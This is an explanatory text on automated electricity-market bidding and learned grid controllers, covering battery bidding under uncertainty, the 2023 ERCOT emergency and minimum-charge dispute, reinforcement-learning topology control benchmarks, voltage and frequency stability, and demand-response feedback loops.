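In *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Yinjun-Wang and Udell (2026) show that a battery too small to affect prices can also bid this way. They simulated the 8 MW, 32 MWh battery described above from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m., using price scenarios based on 2024 prices at one California location. The table gives the value of having one more MWh stored at the start of the evening.

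| Energy stored at 4 p.m. | Normal price uncertainty | 50% more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 MWh | $68.37 | $84.77 |
| 16 MWh | $58.83 | $67.64 |
| 24 MWh | $51.00 | $52.62 |
| 32 MWh | $43.32 | $38.26 |

A battery owner with only one hour of stored energy can sell it in the best of six hours, and larger price swings make that choice more valuable. The owner of a full battery has about four hours of energy to sell in the same six hours, so has to accept some ordinary prices. High offers alone are therefore weak evidence of market power, though the simulation does not show how much of California's $230 gap can be explained without it.

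The scenarios also contain no emergency-level prices. Prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of at most $51 in any hour, or $76 at the highest uncertainty setting, so a price of $5,000 would be more than 60 standard deviations from the mean. The model enforces the battery's energy limit only on average across scenarios, so on an evening when every hour is expensive, the market could accept more sell offers than the battery has energy to deliver.

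### Learning to avoid bad outcomes

Owners with loans to repay may care about their worst days as well as their average revenue. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average loss in the worst cases. At the 95 percent level, it is the average over the worst 5 percent of outcomes. For a loss L and level α,

CVaR = min over τ of { τ + E[max(L − τ, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The best τ is the smallest loss in the worst 5 percent, and the second term adds the average amount by which losses in that group exceed τ.

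Yinjun-Wang and Udell had their battery maximise θ times expected revenue minus (1 − θ) times conditional value at risk (CVaR), with negative revenue counted as a loss. Lowering θ from 1 to 0.7 cut expected revenue by about 5 percent, from $2,405 to $2,287 a day, but raised average revenue in the worst 5 percent of scenarios from −$188 to $533. The battery offered more of its energy at prices it was likely to get and kept a smaller amount at very high prices in case of a spike.

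A learned bidder can also use CVaR, but the protection depends on the training data. In *MARS-DA*, Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained several bidders on PJM prices from 2018 to 2021 and tested them on two later periods. Each bidder divided the output of a simulated 100 MW gas plant between the day-ahead and real-time markets. Their system, MARS-DA, blends a cautious bidder that favours the day-ahead market with a speculative one that favours real time. Maximum drawdown is the largest drop in accumulated earnings from a peak.

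| Bidder | 2022 profit | 2022 maximum drawdown | 2024–25 profit | 2024–25 maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | $67.6 million | 6.8% | $1.5 million | 60.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with CVaR | $61.5 million | 4.0% | $2.9 million | 55.9% |
| MARS-DA | $60.1 million | 2.8% | $4.5 million | 8.1% |

In 2022 the CVaR bidder earned 9 percent less profit than the plain bidder but had a smaller drawdown. By 2024–25 the market had shifted away from the training data, and the CVaR bidder's drawdown was almost as large as the plain bidder's. CVaR is calculated from the worst 5 percent of outcomes seen in training, so it does not account for outcomes missing from the training data.

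MARS-DA held up much better. However, the paper gives two sets of figures for it in 2022, with drawdowns of 2.84 percent and 0.90 percent, so its exact margins are somewhat uncertain. A gas plant is also an easier case than a battery, because selling at 6 p.m. does not stop it from selling at 7 p.m.

### Whether caution about revenue helps the grid

For a battery, caution about revenue can be bad for the grid. In the worked example, selling now earns a certain $100. As long as p is below 95 percent, the worst 5 percent of outcomes from waiting all pay $50. An owner using Yinjun-Wang and Udell's objective would therefore wait only if

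50 + 4,950θp > 100

At θ = 0.7, waiting to sell is worthwhile only if the probability of a spike exceeds 1.44 percent, instead of 1.01 percent. An owner who cared only about the worst 5 percent of outcomes would sell now even if a spike were 90 percent likely.

The result changes if the owner has also sold reserve for the later hour and must pay a penalty F for each MWh missing when the spike comes. Under the model that wrongly puts p at 0.5 percent, an owner who maximises expected revenue will keep the energy only if F is above $5,050. An owner who looks only at the worst 5 percent of outcomes will keep it once F is above $500, because the penalty occurs in a tenth of those outcomes. So risk aversion helps the grid if failing to deliver is among the owner's worst financial outcomes, and otherwise it encourages early sales.

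European reserve markets can already penalize owners who let a battery run empty. In Belgium, a battery that sells the fastest reserve must be able to charge or discharge at the full power it has sold for 25 minutes. A 20 MWh battery that sells 6 MW must therefore keep between 2.5 and 17.5 MWh stored. Owners who fall outside this range risk penalties or exclusion from the market.

Hendrickx, Pavirani and Develder (2026), in *Multi-market value-stacking*, trained a reinforcement-learning controller to trade with the power and energy not committed to reserve. A safety check overrode the controller if the stored energy left the permitted range. Varying the reserve bid every four hours raised profit by 7.56 percent over the best fixed bid, but this is an upper bound because they chose the bids with hindsight. The chosen bids were smaller when prices were volatile, because trading then paid better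 than reserve. That could leave a system operator with fewer reserve offers in the hours when supply is hard to predict, although the trading may help restore balance.

Another option is to pay batteries to keep energy for a critical hour. Tapia and colleagues tested this with a 10 MWh battery that was supposed to end the day holding 5 to 7 MWh. Their reinforcement-learning bidder hardly reacted to payments of up to about $11 an hour and kept trading until hour 23. At $15 it stopped trading in the first hour and collected the payment all day. A second method, which trained the price forecast and the trading decisions together, responded more smoothly. But both tended to finish with 3 to 4 MWh, so a system operator could not have relied on either to meet the target.

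### The Texas emergency of September 6, 2023

On September 6, 2023, ERCOT declared its first emergency since Winter Storm Uri in 2021. Dallas reached 105°F, and demand peaked at 82,705 MW. The sun set about half an hour earlier than in early August, so solar output fell while demand was still high. At 7 p.m., wind output was 1,200 MW below the forecast made an hour earlier, according to FactSet's *ERCOT Declares First Emergency Since Winter Storm Uri* (2023).

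The wind was stronger in South Texas, but a high-voltage line could not safely carry more power north. The American Public Power Association reported that ERCOT had to hold back 1,590 MW of generation in the south. ERCOT's *Summer 2023 Operational and Market Review* (Woodfin and Ögelman, 2023) lists the generally high offer prices of batteries north of the line among the conditions behind the bottleneck. High offers in the north lead the dispatch program to take cheaper southern power first, which loads the line further.

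ERCOT had been drawing on its reserves since 2:57 p.m. and released another 1,100 MW at 6:59. Frequency began to fall at 7:10 and reached 59.77 Hz by 7:25, even though the control room's readings still showed more than 2,000 MW of fast reserve. Operators distrusted the readings, declared a level 2 emergency and disconnected industrial customers who had agreed to this in advance. Frequency was back at 60 Hz by 7:37, and ERCOT did not need controlled outages. Woodfin (2023) told ERCOT's board in *System Operations Update* that a proper response from generators should have prevented the drop. ERCOT was still investigating the faulty readings in October.

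Batteries supplied a record 2,172 MW that evening, just under 3 percent of the total, according to The Texas Tribune. About 3,500 MW of batteries were connected at the time. FactSet reported that their output fell to 164 MW right after the peak and concluded that they lacked the capacity and duration to cover the shortfall. The drop alone does not prove they were empty, because owners also stop selling when prices fall. Woodfin (2024) provided better evidence in *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186*, which reported that several batteries with reserve duties had run out of energy.

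It is harder to say how much energy the rest still held, because ERCOT was not yet publishing regular reports on whether batteries had enough charge for the reserve they had sold. One owner, Enel, said its seven Texas batteries, with a combined capacity of 780 MWh, delivered about 524 MWh, but this does not show how full they were beforehand.

Prices that day reached the $5,000 cap, according to Enverus, an energy data company. Any battery that was empty by then could not sell power at that price. ERCOT does not blame bidding software in its accounts, and a human trader could have made the same mistake. Software can fail in other ways that leave a battery unable to deliver reserve it has sold, as happened at Hornsdale in South Australia in 2019.

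### The dispute over minimum charge

ERCOT had been trying to change the rules since before the emergency. In June 2023 it proposed NPRR 1186, which would have required a battery that sold reserve to hold enough energy to deliver it. For r megawatts of a one-hour reserve, the minimum stored energy x hours into the hour was

r(1 − x)

A battery that sold 50 MW of reserve for one hour would need 50 MWh at the start of the hour, 25 MWh halfway through and nothing at the end. If it had also sold 50 MW for the next hour, it would need 50 MWh again when that hour began. Two other reserves had to last two and four hours, so a battery that sold 50 MW would need 100 MWh for the first or 200 MWh for the second at the start of every hour.

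Woodfin and Seely (2023) made ERCOT's case in *NPRR Comments and Position Statement* nine days before the emergency. They reported that between June 1 and August 24, about a quarter of the batteries providing upward reserve held too little energy to deliver it for the full hour. The median shortfall was only about 7 percent of the obligation, and other plants usually covered the gap. But batteries already supplied 65 percent of the main fast reserve and 82 percent of the reserve that raises output every few seconds to control frequency, and thousands more megawatts of batteries were expected.

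Battery owners objected that the rule would keep energy off the grid when it was most needed. Eolian (2023), a battery developer, argued that a battery called on to deliver reserve would then have to recharge in time for the next hour. Going from supplying 50 MW to drawing 50 MW makes the shortage 100 MW worse. ERCOT replied that nobody has to sell reserve, and that owners could offer less or skip consecutive hours, but it accepted that in a real shortage it might want a battery to keep discharging past the limit. In September it softened the proposal so that 50 MW of the two-hour and four-hour reserves would also require only 50 MWh at the start of each hour, falling to zero by the end.

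Owners also complained about unequal treatment. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Regulator quashes ERCOT state of charge rules for BESS*, they pointed out that penalties already applied to any plant that failed to deliver its reserve. In December 2023 eight storage companies told the regulator, in *Joint ESR Comments to Commission Review of ERCOT Nodal Protocol Revision Request* (2023), that the compliance duties were "exceedingly strict". They added that ERCOT had first introduced charge requirements a year earlier through an operations manual that neither its board nor the regulator had approved. ERCOT responded to the complaint about unequal treatment by saying that gas and coal plants did not routinely sell reserve knowing they lacked the fuel to sustain it.

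ERCOT had the better argument about what battery operators can promise. It used reserves for about six hours on September 6, and a one-hour battery cannot deliver full power for that long, whatever the rules. Recharging during the emergency would do harm, as Eolian said, but that is a reason for operators not to sell the same reserve for consecutive hours. The complaint about equal treatment is harder to dismiss, because the 2021 storm showed that gas plants can also lose their fuel supply.

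The regulator sided mostly with the owners. In January 2024 it struck out the duty to hold enough energy and ERCOT's duty to report violations, which in the worked example means it declined to raise F. Commissioners noted that gas and coal plants faced no similar penalties, according to Utility Dive, and one wrote that Texas would need every megawatt of fast, flexible capacity it could get. ERCOT then dropped a related plan to take back reserve payments from batteries with too little charge. After that, it would check only whether a battery could deliver the promised megawatts at that moment, "regardless of how long" it could sustain them.

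The rest of NPRR 1186 took effect on June 27, 2024, according to ERCOT's *NPRR1186*, but only as a stopgap until ERCOT redesigned its real-time market. It lets the dispatch program leave enough energy in a battery to cover the reserve its owner has sold, and lets ERCOT count stored energy when it decides whether to start more power stations.

The new market began operating in December 2025. Every five minutes, it divides each plant's capacity between energy and reserve, and it models batteries' state of charge directly. Another rule, which ERCOT (2026) lists as approved, adds batteries' state of charge to the information ERCOT publishes. That should help operators and traders notice when batteries counted as reserve hold little energy.

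### When the price rules change

A bidder with a good forecast of supply and demand can still misjudge prices if the pricing rules change. Australia's eastern market changed its pricing rules twice within a few days in June 2022. High fuel costs and plant outages had kept prices high for a week, which triggered a safeguard that capped them at A$300 per MWh instead of the usual A$15,100. The lower cap took effect in Queensland on June 12 and in New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia the next day.

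Many generators had fuel costs above A$300 and withdrew their offers. The system operator, AEMO, had to order plants to run, and on June 15 it suspended the market. It then set prices from a schedule based on averages from recent weeks, and lifted the suspension on June 24.

A cap like this changes what a battery should do, even if the risk of a shortage stays the same. In the worked example, replacing the $5,000 price with $300 raises the probability at which waiting pays from 1 percent to 20 percent. Software that follows the new cap would sell at once and leave the battery empty for the shortage, while software still using the old cap would wait for a price that could no longer occur, which is worse for the owner but might be better for the grid. Recharging could also lose money, because with 15 percent losses, a battery that buys above A$255 cannot break even on a sale at A$300. Prices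 from a fixed schedule no longer show when the grid is short of power, so the system operator has to directly instruct any battery it needs.

Rule changes can also distort prices for months. In June 2023 ERCOT introduced a new reserve and kept the capacity assigned to it out of the energy market, which raised prices to shortage levels when there was no real shortage. The Independent Market Monitor's *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2024) estimates that the change doubled average real-time energy prices between June and December and added more than $12 billion to costs. It also finds that these episodes were hard to predict in the day-ahead market, whereas Woodfin and Ögelman described the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices that summer as normal.

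A bidding model trained on Texas prices from before June 2023 would have predicted too few price spikes that summer. Retraining it on prices from the second half of the year would have led it to predict spikes caused partly by the design of the new reserve. ERCOT began work on changing that design in 2024.

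## Learned controllers for power lines, voltage and frequency

A controller that switches power lines or adjusts voltage affects everyone on the network, whereas bidding software controls one battery at a time. A wrong action at one substation can overload equipment far away. Researchers have tested such controllers largely in simulation, mainly on the problem of overloaded lines.

A line that carries too much power heats up and sags. If operators do not relieve it, protective equipment disconnects it, and its power shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload too. Operators can relieve a line by redispatch, which means paying some generators to produce less and others to produce more. They can also change how lines and generators connect to each other, which costs almost nothing. The number of possible layouts is enormous, and most learned controllers for overloads search for good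 ones.

### States, actions, transitions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats control as a series of decisions. At each time t the controller observes a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) defines the state as the grid's layout, the flow on each line, and the power that each generator produces and each load consumes. The controller can rearrange connections inside a substation, connect or disconnect a line, change a generator's output, or charge and discharge batteries.

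The transition function p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each possible next state. It combines the fixed physics that determines where power flows after a switch with the randomness of demand, wind, sunshine and equipment failures. After each step the controller receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), such as 1 if the grid is still running and 0 if it has collapsed.

The controller's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for the policy that maximises

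E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where γ discounts later rewards, as it does for the battery bidder.

Substations are the source of most of the actions. A typical one in these studies has two busbars, metal bars that join whatever connects to them, and each line, generator or load can connect to either. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, count the possible rearrangements of a substation with L lines, G generators and D loads as

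2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load allows 55 configurations. Each extra line roughly doubles the number, and some substations in the larger test grids have more than 65,000.

### One switching decision

Suppose substation A has two generators, producing 80 MW and 70 MW, and two lines to a city, each with a limit of 90 MW. The longer line has twice the reactance of the shorter one, meaning it opposes the flow of alternating current twice as strongly, so it carries half as much power. The short line therefore carries 100 MW, which is 10 MW over its limit, and the long line carries 50 MW.

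The controller first reads the loading of each line, ρ, which is the line's flow divided by its limit. Here ρ is 1.11 on the short line and 0.56 on the long one. Most controllers act only when at least one line reaches a threshold, often 0.95, so the short line's loading activates the controller.

Next, the controller chooses a change. One option is to put the 80 MW generator and the short line on one busbar, and the 70 MW generator and the long line on the other. Many controllers simulate their best few candidates before choosing one.

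Nobody can direct power down a particular line, but after the split each generator has only one route to the city. The short line now carries 80 MW and the long one 70 MW, so their loadings are 0.89 and 0.78.

Finally, the controller receives a reward. One team defined it as 2 minus the highest loading on the grid, so in this example the reward rises from 0.89 to 1.11. The simulator then advances five minutes, updates demand and weather, and does not allow another change at that substation until a waiting period has passed.

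In the new layout, the 80 MW generator loses its only connection to the grid if the short line fails, and this reward does not measure that weakness.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE, the operator of France's transmission grid, began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network in 2019. Since 2020 entrants have used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which calculates the state of a grid every five minutes. A run fails if any customer or generator loses its connection. In the first competition, controllers had to run a 14-substation grid for a month using only layout changes. A year later the grid had 36 substations, and controllers could choose from about 65,000 actions.

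*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the second competition of 2020, which attracted more than 300 participants. It had two tracks, each with 24 test weeks. In one, a program called the opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable power varied. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing no better than a controller that never acts scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. The last 20 points were for reducing operating costs.

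A team from Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. A hand-written program came second in the renewables track with 49.32. It simulated about 200 promising actions and chose among them. Every learned controller in the top ten also checked its proposed actions by simulation before acting. Huawei's results show roughly how much learning added. A rule-based search scored 40 to 45, a neural network trained to imitate the search scored about 40, and reinforcement learning then raised the network's score to nearly 50.

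The failures were concentrated in difficult conditions. With the opponent active, nine test weeks went unfinished, almost all in winter, when demand was higher. The seven unfinished weeks in the other track had 27 or 32 percent renewable power. Training had covered 10 to 30 percent, so the weeks at 32 percent were only slightly outside that range.

Methods without learning stayed competitive. In 2021 the second-placed entry simulated 208 actions and chose the one with the lowest peak loading. In 2022 the winner used a learned controller with tree search, but the second- and third-placed entries used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning, but it did not improve on their search.

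### Current results

Van der Sar and her co-authors retested the main methods under the same conditions. Their standard learned controller used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each action and limits how much one update can change it. They compared it with a "greedy" rule that simulates every allowed action one step ahead and picks the one that gives the lowest peak loading.

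RL2Grid is a set of standard tasks built on Grid2Op, and each run of a task lasts a month. It tests learned controllers alone and with two rules based on what human operators do. One rule keeps the controller idle while lines are below 95 percent of their limits. The other also restores the original layout when the grid is calm.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) describes a controller inspired by AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. Before acting, the controller explores sequences of future actions in a simulator, running up to 250 simulations per decision. It trains a neural network on the results of these searches.

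The table shows the average share of each run that the grid survived.

| Study | Substations | Switching actions | Controller | Time survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Sar and colleagues | 14 | none | Do nothing | 20.9% |
| | 14 | 133 | Greedy rule | 100% |
| | 14 | 133 | PPO | 87.3% |
| | 14 | 133 | PPO, best settings combined | 96.9% |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14 | 50 | PPO | 74% |
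| | 14 | 50 | PPO with idle rule | 99% |
| | 36, with line outages | 50 | PPO | 6% |
| | 36, with line outages | 50 | PPO with restoring rule | 29% |
| | 118, with line outages | 50 | PPO | 4% |
| | 118, with line outages | 50 | PPO with restoring rule | 28% |
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 | 203 | Tree search with learning | 98.4% |

Time survived can make a controller look more reliable than it is. The PPO controller that lasted 87.3 percent of the time completed only 78.6 percent of its scenarios, so more than one in five ended in collapse. With the best settings combined, it completed 94 percent, while the greedy rule completed all scenarios.

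Zetto and colleagues' 98.4 percent is the best result on a 14-substation grid without unexpected outages for a learned controller that also beat a tuned PPO controller in the same test (91.8 percent). It is an average over four runs of the best level each reached in training. They did not test the greedy rule, and their scenarios seem harder than the survey's, because a controller that did nothing survived 10.5 percent of the time in theirs and 20.9 percent in the survey's. It is therefore unclear whether their controller or the greedy rule would win a direct comparison.

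It is also unclear how much of that performance came from learning. Without a trained network to guide its search, the controller survived about 89.5 percent of the time, almost the same as with the original guidance, and needed less training. Changing the reward made a larger difference. The controller survived 92.8 percent of the time with a reward based on line loadings, and 98.4 percent with a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for failure. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physical rules than in the learned policy.

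The case for learned controllers is stronger on speed. In the survey, the greedy rule took 370 milliseconds per decision and PPO took two. At about 2.8 milliseconds per action, the greedy rule would need over three minutes of each five-minute step to check the 73,000 actions in RL2Grid's largest task, and simulating a larger grid takes longer per action. A learned controller could narrow thousands of options to a short list for a simulator to check, which is close to what the 2020 winners did.

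Learned controllers are less advanced at redispatch (changing generator output) than at switching (changing the grid's layout). On RL2Grid's 14-substation task, a PPO controller limited to redispatch kept the grid running only 17 percent of the time. That matters in an emergency because switching cannot fix some overloads.

### When lines disconnect unexpectedly

The survey repeated its 14-substation tests with an opponent that disconnected lines. No controller completed a single scenario.

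| Controller | Time survived without opponent | Time survived with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy rule, 133 actions | 100% | 9.0% |
| Greedy rule, 9 actions | 52.1% | 9.9% |
| PPO trained without opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO trained with opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| PPO trained with opponent, plus restoring rule | 57.0% | 6.5% |

In a 28-day scenario, 9 percent is about 60 hours and 5.7 percent is about 39 hours. Combining the best settings and training for five times as long raised the learned controller's result to 8.6 percent, still below the greedy rule's.

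Training with outages helped only a little, and it made the controller much worse in calm conditions. A simple rule that reconnects a line as soon as the simulator allows it helped more. When the researchers switched it off, survival fell from 5.7 to 2.5 percent. Without an opponent, the rule made almost no difference, so a developer who tested only in calm conditions might have removed it.

The nine actions in the restricted greedy rule came from an earlier study that had cut the list drastically. They were far too few for ordinary congestion, but did slightly better than the full list when lines kept failing. Van der Sar and colleagues attribute this to the nine actions being more robust. The split at substation A shows how an action can lack robustness, since it ends an overload by removing a backup route.

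These figures probably exaggerate how badly the controllers would cope with a typical outage. According to the survey, the opponent may be too harsh, because another group found that losing certain lines makes this small grid almost impossible to run. A fairer test would remove one line at a time and measure how often the controller keeps the rest within limits. This would be closer to the N−1 rule that real operators follow. Grid2Op does not require controllers to follow that rule, so a controller can earn full reward for a layout that would collapse after the next failure.

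### Why expected reward tolerates rare disasters

Training maximises an average, so small gains in ordinary conditions can outweigh a rare blackout. The 2020 scoring system shows how. Suppose one controller finishes all 24 weeks without reducing costs and scores 80. Another saves enough to score 90 in 23 weeks, but causes an immediate blackout in the last. Its average is

(23 × 90 − 100) / 24 ≈ 82.1

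so it wins. It would keep winning as long as the probability of a blackout stayed below 10/190, or about 5 percent a week. No entrant in 2020 earned the extra points for lower costs, but a commercial controller would have a similar incentive.

Discounting adds to the problem. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per five-minute step, a blackout 24 hours away counts for only 5.5 percent of its full penalty, so the controller will accept a layout that is safe now but dangerous the next evening.

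A developer can increase the penalty, but that works only if the disaster occurs during training. Zetto and colleagues used 1,004 scenarios, so an event with a probability of one in 10,000 per scenario would have less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in the set.

Another approach is to set a separate limit on harm. RL2Grid does this with a cost C for events such as unmet demand or overloaded lines, and a limit τ on the total cost. Training then maximises

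J − λ(E[C] − τ)

where J is the expected reward and the penalty λ rises for as long as the expected cost exceeds the limit. For unmet demand Marchesini and colleagues set τ to zero, which in principle rules out any violation. In practice the controller performed poorly even on the 14-substation grid and frequently broke its limits. Its overloads were more severe than those of controllers trained without any limit. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made it hard to learn anything useful. A penalty in training is in any case different from a shield, which blocks an unsafe action when the controller proposes it.

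### Voltage, frequency and load shedding

Grid2Op itself manages voltage and balances supply and demand, so the survival figures do not measure how well a learned controller would do either task.

Voltage control works on timescales from a fraction of a second for power electronics to minutes for transformers that adjust their voltage ratio in steps. Training on overloads can easily neglect voltage, as one result from the survey shows. A PPO controller that received only line loadings completed 92.8 percent of scenarios, while one that also received voltages and many other measurements completed 78 percent. The ranking changed with other training settings, but Zetto and colleagues also found that controllers learned fastest from line loadings alone. Ignoring voltage does not lower a controller's score in a simulator that regulates voltage itself. On a real grid, the same controller could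 relieve an overloaded line but leave a city with low voltage that it cannot detect.

A controller dedicated to voltage can fail in a different way, because the effect of its actions can reverse under stress. Take a load with resistance R at the end of a line with reactance X, supplied at voltage E. The power it receives is

E²R / (R² + X²)

which is greatest when R = X. When a transformer steps up the customers' voltage, the load draws more current, which has the same effect on the grid as a lower R. As long as R is above X, this delivers more power and the customers' voltage rises. Once R is below X, it delivers less, and their voltage falls further with every attempt to raise it. High demand lowers R and lost lines raise X, so an extreme event pushes the grid toward that point. A controller trained on ordinary days would have learned the wrong response.

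Frequency control has to work within seconds. The most dangerous part of the 2021 Texas emergency lasted less than five minutes and could have fallen between two Grid2Op steps. A frequency controller needs a simulation with much shorter time steps, and at that timescale small delays matter.

Suppose a group of batteries adds K megawatts for every hertz that frequency is below 60, but responds after a delay of τ seconds. If nothing else responds, the deviation x follows

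dx/dt = −a · x(t − τ), with a = 60K / (2E)

where E is now the energy stored in the grid's spinning generators. The oscillations die out only if aτ is less than π/2. With K at 10,000 MW per hertz and 300 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a is 1 and the batteries can be up to 1.57 seconds late. At ERCOT's critical level of 94 gigawatt-seconds, the longest safe delay is 0.49 seconds. A controller with a one-second delay would therefore steady the first grid and destabilise the second. Training only on the grid with more inertia would not reveal the problem, though a stability proof could.

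Emergency load shedding disconnects customers to stop the grid from collapsing. Relays do it automatically in less than a second, and operators do it over minutes, as they did in Texas in 2021. A learned controller could in principle choose how much load to shed, and where, to suit the situation. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists a project at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that was training such controllers by reinforcement learning for real-time emergencies.

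The main danger is disconnecting the wrong amount of load. A controller can estimate lost supply from how fast frequency falls, but the estimate depends on the grid's inertia. If the grid has 94 gigawatt-seconds of stored kinetic energy and the controller has been trained to assume 300, it would estimate a loss of 1,000 MW as nearly 3,200 MW. It would then disconnect about three times as much load as needed, which could push frequency too high. Location also matters, because some of the Texas outages cut power to gas facilities. A controller cannot learn to avoid this from a simulator that represents each load only as a number of megawatts.

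### From the simulator to the control room

Control-room staff work with delayed, incomplete and sometimes wrong measurements, as Texas operators did in 2021. The competition controllers received the complete state of the grid at every step, and their actions took effect within the same simulated step. Training on perfect data gives a controller no practice in handling measurements that are missing, frozen or falsified.

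RL2Grid also simplifies protection equipment by disconnecting a line if it stays overloaded for more than two steps. Real grids have relays with many different settings and automatic schemes that trip generators or lines after particular faults. Cassiadoro and colleagues say that researchers lack both data on these schemes and realistic records of grids under stress. Most available data describe normal operation.

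They also describe an event in Europe in which a device joining two busbars opened and split a substation in two. Power shifted onto other lines and overloaded several of them, and the grid separated into two islands within 20 seconds. Engineers knew that this device could fail, but their studies did not cover it because their model did not represent individual switches inside substations. A learned controller that splits substations on purpose would need a model with that detail, as would the greedy rule and the tree search, whose high scores depend on a simulator that predicts the flows correctly.

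Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff from the French, British and German grid operators, list further differences. Real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of substation nodes. Operators cannot connect every element to every busbar, and they disagree about how often switches can operate without wearing out. Grid2Op's demand and weather data are synthetic.

Cassiadoro and colleagues found in 2021 that most of the machine-learning methods proposed for power systems had never reached real use. Most of their examples of practical use were in forecasting or equipment monitoring. The example closest to direct control was a Siemens product that automatically adjusts network settings as new generators and loads connect, but they gave no performance figures for it. They concluded that AI could assist operators but could not replace the existing real-time tools, and that staff must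 be able to take manual control if a tool malfunctions.

Marot and colleagues likewise expected learned controllers to assist operators instead of acting fully autonomously. The team that won the 2022 competition later published a paper on fitting such a controller into operators' existing routines. In August 2026 Zetto and colleagues still described real deployment as future work that would require less computation, methods that scale to larger networks, and explanations that operators can understand.

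## When many automated systems respond to the same signal

A controller can work well alone and still destabilise the grid when thousands of others respond to the same price, voltage or frequency. Their combined response may change the signal, which makes them all respond again. The controllers may also share a setting or software, so that one fault stops every unit at once.

### Price feedback

Some customers' batteries, car chargers and factories respond to the wholesale price without submitting bids, so the system operator learns how they respond only by watching demand change. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) shows how this can create a feedback loop between price and demand.

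In the simplest version, demand falls by a megawatts for every extra dollar per MWh. The price rises by b dollars per MWh for every extra megawatt of forecast demand, and the operator forecasts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in this one. If λ* is the price at which the market would settle, then

λₜ₊₁ − λ* = −ab(λₜ − λ*)

With a = 10 and b = 0.05, the multiplier is −0.5. A price that is $20 too high cuts demand by 200 MW, which makes the next price $10 too low. Customers then use 100 MW too much, and the price after that is $5 too high. The error halves every interval and soon disappears.

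As supply tightens, each extra megawatt comes from a more expensive plant, so b rises. At b = 0.5 the multiplier is −5, so the same $20 error becomes −$100 after one interval and +$500 after two. The swings grow until the price hits its cap or floor, or until customers have nothing left to switch on or off. The devices behave identically in both cases, so years of smooth operation at ordinary prices would not reveal this instability.

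Roozbehani and colleagues prove more generally that the price settles if, at every price level, demand responds to price less strongly than supply does. In the linear case supply responds by 1/b megawatts per dollar, so the condition is ab < 1. They warn that storage and flexible demand make customers more responsive to price and so push markets towards instability.

The model leaves out line limits, generator limits and reserve shortages. It also assumes that the operator cannot see the response coming. Grid batteries that submit bids are less of a concern, because the dispatch program chooses their output and the price together. If the operator can predict how other customers will respond, it can allow for that when setting the price. Forecasts of large flexible loads, such as ERCOT's, could be used for this.

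### Slowing the response

Devices that respond at different times are less likely to overshoot. Suppose each device checks the price in a given interval with probability q and otherwise keeps its last setting. The multiplier becomes

1 − q(1 + ab)

With ab = 5 and q = 1, every device responds at once and the multiplier is still −5. Lowering q to 0.2 changes the multiplier to −0.2, so the error shrinks by four-fifths each interval.

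The drawback is a slower response to real shortages. With q = 0.2, only 20 percent of the fleet has responded after five minutes and 49 percent after fifteen. That could be too slow in an emergency like the one in Texas in 2021, when operators had nine minutes to restore frequency. A fleet meant to help in such an emergency needs a separate signal that skips the delay, but that signal would make the devices respond simultaneously again.

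Ramp limits restrict how fast devices can change their power. If the whole fleet can move by at most 50 MW per interval, the price in the second example cannot change by more than $25 per interval. But the oscillation can still go on indefinitely. A fleet drawing 20 MW too much cuts 50 MW, ends up 30 MW too low, and then adds the 50 MW back.

The operator can also forecast from average demand over the last n intervals, in which case the price settles if ab is less than n. With ab = 5, the average must cover at least six intervals. But if underlying demand is climbing by 100 MW per interval, a six-interval average will give a forecast that is 350 MW too low, compared with 100 MW for the simpler forecast.

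Devices can also act at the same time without any feedback. If 100,000 car chargers of 7 kW start when a cheap night tariff begins, demand jumps by 700 MW. Spreading the start times randomly over ten minutes turns the jump into a ramp of 70 MW a minute, and the average driver waits five minutes longer. Sending the cheap price to ten groups of customers a minute apart would have a similar effect, but neighbours would briefly pay different prices.

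Air conditioner restarts are harder to spread out. Suppose 100,000 units of 3 kW each run a third of the time, drawing 100 MW on average in total. Switching them all off for an hour cuts demand by 100 MW, but every home is warm by the end of the hour, so all the units start at once and draw 300 MW. A random delay of up to ten minutes helps little if each unit then has to run for an hour. The operator has to release them much more gradually, which leaves some homes hot for longer.

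### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, at 12:33 p.m., mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The blackout affected about 55 million people, according to Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026). It shows that a feedback loop can run through voltage instead of price.

Spanish wind and solar plants generally ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Absorbing reactive power lowers voltage, so voltage rises when these plants produce less. If plants absorb 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt they produce, cutting their output by 500 MW removes 100 megavars of absorption. Voltage also rises when lines carry less power.

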